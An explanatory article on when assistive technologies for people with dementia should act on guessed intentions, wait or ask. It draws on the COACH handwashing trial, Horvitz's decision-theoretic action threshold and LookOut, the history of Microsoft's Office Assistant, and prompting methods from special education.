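# When assistive systems should act on inferred intentions and when they should defer to the user

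## What does it mean for an assistive system to act on a guessed intention?

An assistive system is equipment that helps a person do something that illness, injury or old age has made difficult. Some equipment, such as a grab rail, does nothing until somebody uses it. Many computerised systems instead follow a person through cameras or household sensors, estimate what the person is trying to do, and act on that estimate, for example by playing a recording that names the next step in washing or by sending an alert to a relative's phone. An inferred intention is the system's guess about the person's goal, usually with a probability attached. The system's initiative is how far it acts on that guess without an instruction. Engineers have built many of these systems for people with dementia, and much of the evidence on how far a system should act on a guess comes from that work.

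Two cases illustrate the problem. In the first, a man with dementia is washing his hands beneath an overhead camera. He has turned on the tap and wet his hands, but then he pauses with the soap in front of him. In the second, a woman with dementia who lives alone gets out of bed at two in the morning and walks down the hall to her front door. A movement sensor in the hall detects her.

Both people are fictional, though they have close counterparts. The washbasin case follows the set-up in *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008), a trial of a computerised prompter with six people at a long-term care facility in Toronto, one of them a man of 81. The woman at the door resembles Rose, whose story appears in the Alzheimer's Society's charter *Dementia-friendly technology*. Rose lived in a flat in Hull, in a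 building staffed only by day. She would wake disoriented, walk the corridors and sometimes knock on neighbours' doors, and once she left the building. She agreed to sensors on her bed and door. The door sensor alerted the council's out-of-hours team if she left the flat between 10 pm and 7 am and did not return within five minutes. The bed sensor alerted them if her bed was empty for fifteen minutes, in case she had fallen. The team went out seven times in four months.

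### Dementia, daily tasks and carers

Dementia is a decline in memory and thinking that interferes with everyday tasks and worsens over time. Several diseases cause it, most often Alzheimer's. WHO's *Dementia* (2026) reports that 57 million people had dementia in 2021. Early signs it lists include losing track of time, confusion in familiar places, trouble with familiar tasks and trouble finding words. Care workers call basic self-care tasks such as washing, dressing and eating activities of daily living. As these become harder, someone else has to remind the person, steady them or take over. That carer is often a relative or friend. According to WHO, informal carers give an average of five hours of care and supervision a day, and women provide 70 per cent of all care hours.

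Studies of assistive systems often describe participants by their score on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short interview, scored out of 30, that tests orientation in time and place, memory, calculation and language. *The Influence of Age, Gender and Education on Neuropsychological Test Scores* notes that older and less educated people score lower. Clinicians commonly set the cut-off for suspected dementia at about 24. Mihailidis and colleagues classed scores of 20 to 25 as mild impairment, 10 to 19 as moderate and below 10 as severe.

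The MMSE score is a rough guide to what somebody can do at a basin. *Review of brief cognitive tests for patients with suspected dementia* points out that the test does not examine executive function, the ability to plan and order one's actions, which handwashing relies on heavily. In the Toronto trial, the 81-year-old man had the highest score of the six participants, 19 at the start. Without the prompter, he completed an average of 3.6 of the five steps without a carer's help, while an 87-year-old woman who had scored 12 completed all five. Six people are too few to show how scores relate to ability in general, but a designer who set the amount of help by MMSE score alone would have given the man less help than the woman, although he needed more.

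### Activity, want and interest

People move from asking what the man at the basin is doing to asking what he wants, and then to asking what would be good for him, without noticing that the question has changed. A system's designers can do the same.

The user's activity is much clearer than his intention. The water is running, his hands are wet, and he is not reaching for the soap. He may have forgotten the soap, be waiting for the water to warm up, or think that he has finished. He may also want to wash his face. Mihailidis and colleagues report that some earlier users of their system washed their faces and others washed the towel. In their trial, a carer brought each participant to the basin and asked for clean hands, so the carer set the goal and the system only had to work out the next step. At home there is often no such request, so the system must also infer the goal, which is harder.

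The man at the basin may also have forgotten the goal itself. In *SN̈AP*, Hoey, Monk and colleagues designed prompts for making tea by modelling the state of the task, the person's behaviour and the person's mental abilities separately. They also distinguished remembering a goal from being able to carry it out. Someone who has put coffee granules in a cup must remember that the next step is to boil water before help with recognising the kettle is any use. If the man has forgotten why he is at the basin, he has no present intention for a system to infer. A prompt to use the soap may at best restore the intention he had a minute ago, and at worst give him one he never had.

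His interest includes having clean hands and, probably, washing them himself at his own pace. A carer who reaches over and soaps them gets his hands clean but keeps him from doing it himself.

The woman at the door raises the same questions with more at stake. She may be walking there because she believes it is morning, heard a knock, wants to check the lock, or wants some air. Being warm and safe is in her interest, and so is deciding for herself when to leave her own home. An observer who assumes she is trying to leave and concludes that somebody must stop her has inferred what she wants from what she is doing, and what is in her interest from what she wants, without evidence for either inference.

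By day, Rose agreed that somebody should check on her at night, but at night she got up and walked. The sensors served her earlier wish, which may not have matched what she wanted when she opened the door. Under the charter, professionals should seek the person's own views and consent, and fall back on previous wishes and best interests only if the person lacks the capacity to consent.

### From sensor readings to a probability

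Sensors can't detect a goal directly, so a system has to infer it from readings, such as the position of a pair of hands, and a list of possible goals its designers chose. For each goal it needs two estimates: how likely the goal is before any reading comes in, and how likely the reading would be if the person had that goal. It multiplies the two estimates for each goal, then scales the results so that they add up to one, which gives a probability for each goal (this is Bayes' rule). Suppose the woman is going to the toilet on 80 per cent of her night walks, checking the lock on 10 per cent, and meaning to go out on 10 per cent. The sensor by the front door fires on 5 per cent of the toilet trips and on 90 per cent of the other walks. When it fires, the probability that she wants the toilet drops from 80 per cent to 18, and the other two goals rise to 41 per cent each. A better door sensor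 would not separate those two goals, because checking the lock and leaving the house look alike from the hall, but a sensor on her coat hook might.

Sensor readings are also sometimes wrong. In the COACH trial, the system could mistake a touch on the taps for turning on the water and might then prompt for the wrong step. Hoey and colleagues account for this by measuring how often each sensor misses an event and how often it fires without one, and including both rates in the calculation. Correcting for sensor errors does not help when the user's goal is missing from the system's list, because the system gives that goal no probability.

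When a system passes on an inference, it should include the probability that the inference is correct. *First, Cause No Harm* (Miller, Haigh and Dewing, 2002) gives the example of a carer at a distance who wants to know whether an elderly relative has got up. The system has detected only movement in the kitchen at 9:03, from which it infers that she is up. Miller, Haigh and Dewing argue that reporting her as up on that evidence alone would be unacceptable and potentially dangerous.

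### How far a system can go

A system that has guessed a user's intention can respond in several ways. The table orders these responses by how much initiative the system takes, with an example from each case.

| Level | What the system does | At the washbasin | At the front door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Goes on sensing and does nothing else | Waits to see if he reaches for the soap | Waits to see if she turns back |
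| Remind | States the task, the next step or a relevant fact | "The soap is next" | "It's two in the morning" |
| Offer | Proposes help and waits for a yes | Offers to show a video of the step | Offers to ring her daughter |
| Ask | Puts a question and lets the answer decide | "Have you finished washing?" | "Are you going out?" |
| Act | Does something itself | Dispenses soap | Turns on the hall light |
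| Call a carer | Hands the situation to a human being | Summons the carer from the next room | Alerts a night team |
| Prevent | Stops the person from doing something | Shuts off the water | Keeps the door locked |

Systems usually combine several levels. COACH could watch, give a brief or more detailed spoken prompt, add a video demonstration, or call the carer, but it never touched the taps. The University of Bath's smart homes reminded residents to turn off a tap or cooker and could also switch appliances off directly, according to Medical Xpress' *New 'smart' homes for dementia sufferers* (2009). Disabled Living Foundation's *Living with dementia* describes a recorded message that plays when somebody approaches the door from inside, for instance to remind them to put the chain on before opening it to a caller. East Lothian Council recommends ordinary door sensors that alert somebody else,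 with an optional delay of a few minutes.

A system can intervene more strongly as time passes. Orpwood's *The design and evaluation of new technologies to support people with dementia* starts from what a carer does, which is to notice a problem, prompt, intervene if there is no response, and reassure. In its night-time example, the light fades on when a man gets out of bed, and a voice tells him, "I've turned the toilet light on for you dad". If he walks about, the house does nothing at first. After ten minutes the voice suggests going back to bed, and after fifteen the house alerts the care staff. The system doesn't need a confident guess about why he got up, because it relies mostly on elapsed time, and the delays let him show that he needs no help.

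The order is one of initiative, and other qualities do not rise neatly along with it. Turning on a light counts as acting, yet it may disturb a sleepy person less than a voice in the dark. Calling a carer comes near the top, yet it can get by with a cruder guess than many of the levels below it. Miller and colleagues compare a system that must recognise a heart attack and summon an ambulance with one that tells a carer the client has not moved for some time. The second makes more work for the carer, but it has to be right about much less. (Formal scales of automation divide this ground more finely.)

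### False and missed interventions

At any level, a system can go wrong by stepping in or by staying out. A false intervention is one the person did not need or want. A missed intervention is a failure to help when the person needed or wanted it. Mihailidis and colleagues scored COACH this way, using terms from signal detection theory, and the table gives their counts from 750 scored occasions.

| | Help needed or wanted | Help neither needed nor wanted |
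|---|---|---|
| System steps in | Correct intervention, or hit (147) | False intervention, or false alarm (152) |
| System stays out | Missed intervention, or miss (18) | Correct restraint, or correct reject (433) |

How accurate COACH looks depends on the denominator. It missed 18 of 165 errors (10.9 per cent) and prompted wrongly on 152 of the 585 occasions when the participant was doing nothing wrong (26 per cent). The person at the basin may care more about the share of prompts that were false alarms, which was 152 of 299, or slightly more than half. That share is so much higher than 26 per cent because occasions when nothing was wrong far outnumbered errors, and the same will hold wherever people manage most of a task by themselves. How sure a system should be before it steps in depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm.

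The counts also use handwashing mistakes as a stand-in for need or want, which the raters could not see. One participant, a woman of 89, regularly left out the soap, ignored COACH's prompts to use it and responded only when a human carer told her to. Each of those prompts followed an error, so it counted as a hit whether or not she wanted soap. At the front door, this substitution does not work at all. If the woman wants to go out and the lock holds, the intervention is wrong by the standard of her wishes but may be correct by someone else's judgement of her safety. Anyone who reports an error rate for such a system has already chosen between those standards, and whether the second may ever override the first is a question of ethics and law.

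### Why assistive technology met the problem early

Most automation relies on a person to make sure it behaves sensibly. Miller and colleagues observe that a thermostat works partly because a householder checks that the setting is right and the furnace is running. They also recall the Office Assistant in Microsoft Word, which offered people help with writing a letter when they were doing something else. This was annoying, but users could close the assistant and carry on.

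A person with dementia may be unable to put a command into words, notice that a smart home has misinterpreted the situation, or work out how to stop it. Mihailidis and colleagues therefore required COACH to run without any user input, because they thought it unreasonable to expect even a button press from people with Alzheimer's or overworked carers. Miller and colleagues reached a similar rule on safety grounds, because a system that depends on the client's input may fail just when the client most needs help. Their paper was part of AAAI's July 2002 workshop *Automation as Caregiver*, which also included Christopher Geib's *Problems with Intent Recognition for Elder Care*. A system that cannot rely on the user to tell it anything has to act mostly on guesses.

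Human carers could do the watching instead, and many do. Lancioni, Desideri and colleagues, in *Technology options to help people with dementia or acquired cognitive impairment*, doubt that this is a good general solution, because carers may lack the time and energy, and people who perform tasks under supervision can come to feel dependent and inadequate. An oversold machine is no better. Miller and colleagues most fear a situation in which the system fails, the carer has stopped checking because the system is there, and the elderly person can neither fix the problem nor call for help.

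Some users can give instructions, though, and systems should not treat every user as unable to. The review by Lancioni and colleagues covers 30 studies with 302 participants, and its systems range from prompters that work out the right moment automatically to tablets that the person operates. Users may also object to a prompt. When COACH wrongly prompted the 87-year-old woman, she would often ask what she had done and then tell it to shut up. This was a clear refusal, but COACH took its information from the positions of her hands and the towel and could not respond to her words. Besides their rule against depending on the client's input, Miller and colleagues have another that no system should shut such input out.

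## When is acting on a guess better than waiting or asking?

A system that acts mostly on guesses needs a rule for how good a guess must be before it acts. The best-known comes from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research argued that software should act unasked only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than doing nothing. Horvitz had office workers in mind, but the same rule applies to the man at the washbasin.

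### The action threshold

Horvitz starts with one goal and one action. The user either has the goal or doesn't, and the system either acts or waits, so there are four possible outcomes. Each outcome has a utility, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good it is for the user. For example, the goal might be to get help with the soap, and the action might be to squirt soap from a dispenser into the man's hands. The figures here are illustrative.

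| | He wants help with the soap | He doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| System dispenses soap | 1 | 0 |
| System waits | 0.4 | 1 |

Unwanted soap is the worst outcome. Waiting when he does want help is less bad, because he may still find the soap himself.

Let p be the probability that he wants help, given what the sensors have picked up. The expected utility (EU) of each choice is the average of its two utilities, weighted by how likely each is:

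EU(act) = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

EU(wait) = p × u(wait, goal) + (1 − p) × u(wait, no goal)

With the figures in the table, EU(act) is simply p, and EU(wait) is 1 − 0.6p. As p rises, acting becomes more attractive and waiting less so. The probability at which the two are equal is the action threshold, p*. Setting the two equations equal and collecting terms gives:

p* × [u(act, goal) − u(wait, goal)] = (1 − p*) × [u(wait, no goal) − u(act, no goal)]

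The bracket on the left is the utility the man loses if the system waits when he wants help. Call it C_missed, the cost of a missed intervention. The bracket on the right is what he loses if the system acts when he doesn't, which is C_false, the cost of a false intervention. Solving for p* gives:

p* = C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

Here C_false is 1 and C_missed is 0.6, so p* is 1 / 1.6, or 0.625. If the system estimates the probability at 0.7, dispensing soap is worth 0.70 and waiting is worth 0.58, so it should dispense. At 0.5, dispensing is worth 0.50 and waiting is worth 0.70, so it should wait.

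How likely an inferred goal must be before the system acts on it depends only on how harmful a missed intervention is relative to a false one. If the two are equally harmful, the system should act whenever the inferred goal is more likely right than wrong. If a missed intervention does nine times as much harm, the threshold drops to a probability of 0.1. Most of the system's interventions may then be false even though the threshold is right, as can happen with a smoke alarm that often goes off over burnt toast.

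In the Toronto trial, slightly more than half of COACH's prompts were false alarms. By the same reasoning, these prompts did more good than never prompting only if a missed error harms the person at least slightly more than a false prompt does. Judging the system's record as good or bad therefore requires a view on how the two harms compare.

The harm from acting wrongly or failing to act also changes from moment to moment. Horvitz points out that an unwanted window bothers people more when they are concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and less when a large screen leaves room for it. Someone in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold.

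### Adding a question

The system could also ask the man whether he wants soap. Suppose asking is worth 0.8 if he wants help, a little less than giving it, since he has to deal with the question. If he doesn't want help, asking is worth 0.7, which is worse than leaving him alone but much better than giving him unwanted soap. The expected utility of asking is then 0.7 + 0.1p. Asking is better than waiting when p is above about 0.43, and acting is better than asking when p is above about 0.78. The system should therefore ask when p is between these two thresholds, rather than switch from waiting to acting at a single one.

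Now suppose the man cannot answer reliably, and asking is worth only 0.5 if he wants help and 0.6 if he doesn't. Its expected utility is 0.6 − 0.1p. Asking beats waiting only if p is above 0.8 and beats acting only if p is below about 0.55, so it is never the best choice.

| Probability that he wants help | Wait | Act | Ask, reliable answers | Ask, unreliable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
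| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.51 |

A simple model of the man's answers produces these utilities for asking. Suppose that the question itself lowers his utility by 0.1, and that the system then does what he tells it, treating silence as a no. The higher pair of utilities results if he says yes five times in six when he wants help and one time in five when he doesn't. The lower pair results if he says yes a third of the time when he wants help and 30 per cent of the time when he doesn't. In that second case his answers carry almost no information, so the system bothers him with a question and then chooses between acting and waiting more or less at random. If his answers had nothing to do with what he wants, asking could not be the best choice under any set of utilities, because following his answers would mean choosing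 at random between acting and waiting, which can't be better than choosing the better of the two from the start.

People with severe dementia may not understand a question, may forget it before they answer, or may say yes to everything, so the advice "if in doubt, ask" fails for them, although it is sensible for most software. If the probability that a man wants soap is 0.7, the system would ask him if he can answer but dispense the soap without asking if he can't, which would be a mistake three times in ten. The people least able to object would get more unrequested action, although they may need no more help than anyone else.

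The severity of someone's dementia does not determine whether a designer should raise or lower the threshold for acting. A false intervention is worse for a person who cannot stop the machine, and doubling C_false in the example to reflect this raises the threshold from 0.625 to about 0.77. But that person may also be less able to recover when the system fails to help, and doubling C_missed as well returns the threshold to 0.625.

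A diagnosis also isn't enough to determine whether a person can answer. The woman who told COACH to shut up, for example, could answer perfectly well. A designer has to find out how reliable a particular person's answers are, and that will depend partly on how the system asks.

### LookOut, and doing less

Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When a user opens a message, LookOut estimates the probability that she will want to check her calendar or make an appointment. It does this with a support vector machine, a program that learns from examples to sort items into two classes. Horvitz first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

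LookOut can then wait, ask whether she wants help, or go ahead. If it goes ahead, it searches the message for a date and time, opens the calendar and fills in a draft appointment for her to correct. It comes with default utilities, but she can enter her own or set the two thresholds directly. She can also have it act only when she clicks an icon. In that mode, she can have it display a red check mark whenever it would otherwise have acted, so she can see how good its guesses are before she lets it act unprompted.

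A correct offer can still come too early, while the user is reading. Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on a message before they turned to scheduling. The delay grew with the length of the message and then levelled off, so LookOut bases its waiting time on message length. It can also adjust the delay to one person's habits.

If LookOut asks an office worker whether she wants help and she says "go away" or closes the message, it disappears. If she ignores it, it waits before apologising and disappearing. It waits longer if it calculates that an appointment is likely or hears her say "hmm". Treating her silence as a no does little harm, because she can still click the icon if she changes her mind. A man with dementia who says nothing may not have understood the question, and he has no icon to click later.

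Horvitz describes LookOut in detail but reports no trial of whether people did better with it than with ordinary Outlook. Besides the threshold, the paper's main contribution is one of its twelve design principles, that a system should prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut can't work out the day of a meeting, it opens the calendar at the right week instead of guessing the day, and leaves the rest to the user.

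A smaller action gives up some of the benefit of a correct guess to reduce the harm of a wrong one. Suppose the system at the basin shines a small light on the soap bottle instead of squirting soap, and that this is worth 0.8 if the man wants help and 0.9 if he doesn't. The light is then better than waiting once the probability that he wants help passes 0.2, and better than dispensing soap until that probability reaches about 0.82. It is also better than asking, even if he answers reliably, at any probability short of certainty, and it doesn't depend on an answer. If someone can't answer questions, a designer might therefore do better to look for a smaller action than to fine-tune the threshold for a large one.

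The smaller action must do little harm when the guess is wrong and still help when it is right. A man who has lost his place may find a vague prompt such as "carry on" harder to follow than "use the soap".

### Where the assumptions fail

A threshold of 0.625 is meaningful only if the system's probabilities are calibrated, so that the person wants help on about 70 per cent of the occasions when the system estimates a probability of 0.7. Horvitz doesn't test LookOut's calibration, and the training data give some reason to doubt it, because half of the messages concerned the calendar. If only a tenth of a user's real mail does, and nobody has corrected for the difference, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.2. LookOut keeps learning from its user's own mail, which may correct this over time. A prompter tuned on people who often forget the soap would likewise give many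 unnecessary prompts to someone who seldom forgets it.

Utilities are harder to check than probabilities because nobody can observe them directly, and what a designer can count may be a poor substitute. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Need Help?*, tested a programming assistant that makes suggestions without waiting for a request, and found that it raised the number of tasks people completed by 12 to 18 per cent on average. Between 80 and 90 per cent of participants preferred it to an assistant that only answered requests. But only half preferred the versions that made suggestions more often, despite the gain in productivity, and usage records show that people copied suggestions into their code less often when there were too many of them. A designer who equated utility with completed tasks would have set the threshold for making suggestions too low for half of these users.

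The worked example also assumes that correct help is as good for the man as having needed none. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) hypothesizes that unrequested help from an AI system can threaten people's view of themselves, even if it is identical to the help they would have requested. If so, correct help might be worth only 0.8, and the threshold would rise to about 0.71. The harm that wrong and missed interventions do to people can't be derived from the formula and has to be measured.

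One partial remedy is to let people rate for themselves how bad different outcomes would be. In *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues describe a system that decides when to interrupt someone with a message. It rates how bad an interruption would be according to what the person seems to be doing, such as concentrating alone or talking to a visitor, and users can adjust the ratings with sliders. This works for people who can predict what will annoy them and operate a slider. For others, a relative or carer would have to set the ratings, and a tired carer might rate a missed intervention as worse than the person would.

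After the front door sensor fired, none of the woman's three possible goals had a probability above 41 per cent, so a system that tested each goal against a threshold of 0.625 would do nothing. A better method is to multiply each action's utility under each goal by the probability of that goal, add up the results for each action and pick the action with the highest total. Turning on the hall light may well score highest, since it helps her whichever goal she has. A modest action is attractive here because it often suits several goals, so the system needn't know which one is right.

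The simple rule also treats waiting as final, though the man may reach for the soap in the next few seconds and make his intention clear. If five more seconds would settle the matter, and the delay reduced the value to him by 0.05, then at a probability of 0.7 waiting would be worth 0.95, against 0.77 for asking and 0.70 for acting at once. Waiting might still be best even if it only made his intention somewhat clearer. Horvitz, in *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, later included pausing for further sensing among the things a system should consider. In the message system that Horvitz and colleagues describe, a device can hold a message until a good moment to interrupt, but only up to a deadline. They also describe DeepListener, a voice-controlled system that first gives a faint visual sign that it may have heard a command, then asks for clarification,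 and only then carries the command out.

A system that prompts a man at a washbasin must choose every few seconds whether to act on a guess, wait or ask, and each prompt changes what he does next. To choose well over the whole task, the system needs a model of the sequence of prompts and responses, which the threshold rule does not provide.

### The Office Assistant

Two years before the LookOut paper, Microsoft released Office 97 with the Office Assistant, an animated character, by default a paperclip, that people called Clippy. It soon became notorious for offering help nobody had asked for, and Microsoft (2001) announced that the next version of Office would have it turned off by default. The Assistant grew out of research by Horvitz's group, but whether its failure is evidence against acting on inferred goals depends on which parts of that research reached the product.

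*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998) describes an early experiment from a research project that began in 1993. People worked on spreadsheet tasks while experts in another room watched a copy of their screens and typed advice, which the users thought came from an experimental help system. The experts could often work out what a user was trying to do, but they found it difficult, and their mistakes were harmful. Users took bad advice seriously and tried the features it mentioned, which the experts took as a sign that they had guessed correctly, so they gave more of the same advice. With practice, the experts became more cautious and began to phrase advice conditionally and break it into small steps.

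The same thing could happen at the washbasin, with worse consequences. If a man picks up the soap because a voice told him to, he seems to confirm that he wanted it. A system that learns from his actions will then assign a higher probability to a guess that may have been wrong, and its probabilities will become less well calibrated with every prompt he obeys.

The group's prototype for the spreadsheet program Excel estimated which of about 40 problems a user might have and, separately, how likely the user was to want any help at that moment. If that likelihood passed a threshold the user had set, a small window appeared with suggestions and a "volume control" for changing the threshold. If the user ignored the window, it vanished with a short apology, and the prototype offered no more help until its guess about the problem changed. Horvitz and colleagues report that much of this never got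 into Office 97.

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of guesses | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each program, with shallower models |
| User's skill | Stored profile, updated over time | No stored profile |
| Evidence from actions | Patterns of actions over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| User's typed question | Combined with evidence from actions | Analysed separately |
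| Unrequested help | When the probability passes the user's threshold | Tips from a simple set of rules |

The Bayesian part of the Assistant worked only when a user asked it something. The unrequested tips came from separate rules that Microsoft's Office team had added. Horvitz says in *Lumiere Project* that the researchers were worried when they heard of this plan, because they thought the tips would distract people. Soon after the product's release, he played down its intelligence, explaining that it used keywords to guess what users were asking about (Salon, 1997). The researchers' conference paper calls their prototypes the basis of the Office Assistant, but the abstract of *The Lumiere Project* on Microsoft's website calls them the basis only for "components of" it.

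So Microsoft never tested the threshold rule on Office users, and the rule might not have saved the Assistant. In "042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown", a chapter of his memoir Hardcore Software, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky gives the product team's version of events and rejects the complaint that Office used too little of the researchers' technology. He recalls that deciding when the Assistant should appear was the hardest part of the work, and says that the artificial intelligence of the time could not do this because Office had too many commands and too many possible decisions at any moment.

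He also regards the Assistant's response to letter writing as a more basic mistake. When somebody opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name and pressed return, the Assistant remarked that they seemed to be writing a letter and offered help. Its inference about what they were doing was surely right nearly every time. A threshold rule would also have led it to act if its designers had defined the goal as writing a letter. But most people writing a letter don't want help with it, and the goal that matters is wanting help, which is why the Lumière prototype estimated that separately. Anyone who accepted the offer got a complicated series of options, most of which went unused, which is roughly the opposite of doing less.

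In *Be Quiet?*, Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko tried to find out whether people disliked the Assistant because it spoke up unasked or because what it said was no use. They had 49 students edit a document in an unfamiliar program with 18 keyboard commands to remember. Some students had a printed manual, some had an on-screen assistant that answered questions, and some had an assistant that also made suggestions. A hidden experimenter controlled both assistants. The experimenter could suggest a command only if the student was doing something the slow way or would obviously need it next, and could not suggest the same command twice.

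The students with the suggesting assistant were no faster, taking 874 seconds on average, against 869 with the assistant that only answered and 805 with the manual. These differences were well within chance. But students in both assistant groups felt strongly that its help was valuable, so unrequested advice evidently need not annoy people if it is competent and sparing. The Assistant's manner may also have mattered. Swartz, in *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, found that people's responses to such characters also depend on how the software labels them, what they look like and whether they tell jokes or observe ordinary manners, none of which would have been fixed by a different threshold for offering help.

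## How do therapists decide how much help to give?

Special education teachers, therapists and care workers decide every day how much help to give, and they rarely do it by estimating probabilities. Many use least-to-most prompting, where a prompt is a cue that helps someone carry out a step, such as a spoken reminder or a hand on the elbow. The helper first lets the person try the step alone, then adds help one level at a time until he does it. She learns how much help he needs from how he responds, so she doesn't have to guess beforehand.

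### One step at the washbasin

The National Professional Development Center on Autism Spectrum Disorders' *Evidence-Based Practice Brief* (2010) gives detailed instructions for people who teach autistic children and young people. The teacher begins by identifying the natural cue, which should set off the action once the teaching is over. In one example, the cue for washing hands is having dirty hands after finger painting. The teacher may add "Time to wash your hands" to let the child know that it is time to act, without explaining how.

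The table applies the method to the man who has wet his hands and paused in front of the soap. In this example, he does nothing until the last level, and the helper waits five seconds each time.

| Seconds since he paused | Level | What the helper does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent | Waits, with the soap in view |
| 5 | Verbal prompt | Tells him to use the soap |
| 10 | Gestural prompt | Tells him again and points to the bottle |
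| 15 | Model prompt | Pumps soap onto her own hands |
| 20 | Physical prompt | Guides his hand to the pump |

If he reaches for the soap at any point, the helper praises him and moves on to the next step, again starting with no help. If he does something wrong, she interrupts him and gives the next prompt straight away. If he does nothing, she waits until the response interval ends before giving the next prompt.

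The brief recommends an interval of three to five seconds, the same at every level so that the learner knows what to expect. To choose the interval, the teacher times how long the learner takes to respond when he knows what to do, then adds a couple of seconds. The interval is only the time allowed for starting, so a child might have six seconds to begin writing his name and two and a half minutes to finish.

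The interval before a prompt serves partly as an action threshold. If it is too short, the helper prompts a man who was about to pick up the soap, which is a false intervention, and if it is too long, a man who needs the prompt is left waiting.

The order of the prompts can vary. Someone who dislikes touch needs a different final prompt, and a demonstration doesn't help someone who can't imitate. The brief allows three to five levels in practice, because each extra level delays the help that works, and someone who has to wait may lose attention or become disruptive. It also warns that the method suits people who respond on impulse less well than people who wait when they don't know what to do.

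How much the delay matters depends on how often the person can manage with little help. Suppose a man does 60 per cent of steps unaided, and needs a verbal prompt for 20 per cent, a gesture for 10 per cent, and a model or physical guidance for 5 per cent each. With the timings in the table, he waits less than four seconds per step on average. A helper who guided his hands every time would save him those seconds, but would give him more help than he needed on 95 per cent of steps. If he instead needs physical guidance for 80 per cent of steps and each of the other levels accounts for 5 per cent, the average wait is 17.5 seconds, and most of the prompts he gets don't help him.

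The last level must be a controlling prompt, one that gets the person to do the step. If a learner keeps making mistakes even then, the teacher should, according to the brief, find a more controlling one. This makes sense for a child whose teacher has good reason to want him to learn to wash his hands. But under the rule for moving up, every silence counts as a need for more help, whether the man is slow, hasn't understood or doesn't want any soap. Horvitz's email assistant, LookOut, took silence as a no. Least-to-most prompting can show how much help a person needs with a step someone else has chosen, but not whether that person wants to do it.

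### Starting with more help

The method grew out of attempts to teach self-care to people with intellectual disabilities. Horner and Keilitz (1975), in *Training mentally retarded adolescents to brush their teeth*, divided toothbrushing into small steps and taught each one with chances to do it alone, spoken instructions, modelling, demonstration and physical assistance. A working paper on the programme, *Training of Toothbrushing Behaviors of Mentally Retarded Adolescents* (1974), reports that the eight participants lived in an institution and had a mean IQ of 43.1. All eight improved, and six met the target of brushing correctly in two of three consecutive sessions. Four participants earned tokens as well as social rewards, but all eight received help in the same order, so the study doesn't show that this order was better than another. By 1988, when Doyle and colleagues reviewed the research,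 special educators knew the procedure as the system of least prompts.

Two other procedures start with a prompt that is sure to work. In most-to-least prompting, the helper might guide the person's hand to the soap at first, then only touch his wrist, then only point. In time delay, she keeps the same prompt but waits longer before giving it, so that he has a chance to act first.

| Procedure | Early attempts | Later attempts | What it assumes |
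|---|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most | No help, then more each time the person fails | The same, though he should succeed at lower levels | Mistakes do little harm, and people learn by trying |
| Most-to-least | Enough help to ensure success | Less help as he keeps succeeding | People learn the mistakes they practise |
| Time delay | A sure prompt at once | The same prompt after a fixed or growing wait | He will wait for help if he doesn't know what to do |

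Nearly all the studies that compare these procedures are single-case experiments, in which researchers measure a few people many times and compare each person's results under different conditions, rather than comparing the averages of large groups. This can show clearly which procedure works best for the people in the study, but not for anyone else.

Libby, Weiss and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Most-to-Least and Least-to-Most Prompting*, taught autistic children to build Lego structures. All the children learned with most-to-least prompting and made fewer errors with it, but three of them learned faster with least-to-most. A plausible reason is that a teacher who starts with a lot of help keeps giving it for a while after the child no longer needs it. In a second experiment, the researchers added a short delay to most-to-least prompting so that the child could start before any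 help came. The children then learned almost as fast as with least-to-most and still made fewer errors. This is perhaps the most useful result in the literature for anyone designing a prompter, because it suggests that a brief pause can provide much of the benefit of letting people try, without a long series of weak prompts.

Least-to-most prompting might do badly in some studies because the prompts in the middle don't work for a particular child and waste time. Cengher and colleagues therefore first found out which type of prompt worked best for each of three autistic preschoolers learning to follow one-step directions. According to Schnell and colleagues (2020), most-to-least was still more efficient for all three. But when Schnell and colleagues ran a similar check on each child in their own study, *Assessment to identify learner‐specific prompt and prompt‐fading procedures*, least-to-most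 was the fastest for every child. So a poor choice of prompts can't fully explain the conflicting results.

The type of task may matter. In *Matching training procedures to outcomes*, McConville and colleagues (1998) suggest most-to-least for structured tasks such as making lunch, and least-to-most for social ones such as answering another child's question. Handwashing would then call for most-to-least. However, they studied only three students, and a later government review judged their data insufficient.

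Time delay has compared favorably with least-to-most prompting. Jones Ault, Wolery and colleagues (1988), in *Comparison of response prompting procedures in teaching numeral identification to autistic subjects*, used both methods every day with three students. Two learned 16 numerals, and the third learned none with either method. Time delay was faster on four measures of efficiency. But naming a numeral differs from washing one's hands, because a child who has never learned the numeral's name can't work it out by trying.

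The one sizeable randomised trial among these comparisons is reported in *A randomized clinical trial of three prompting systems to teach tact relations* (Cihon and colleagues, 2020). It taught 27 autistic children to name common objects, assigning each child to time delay, most-to-least prompting or a flexible method in which the therapist used her judgement. The three methods worked equally well. The trial did not test least-to-most prompting.

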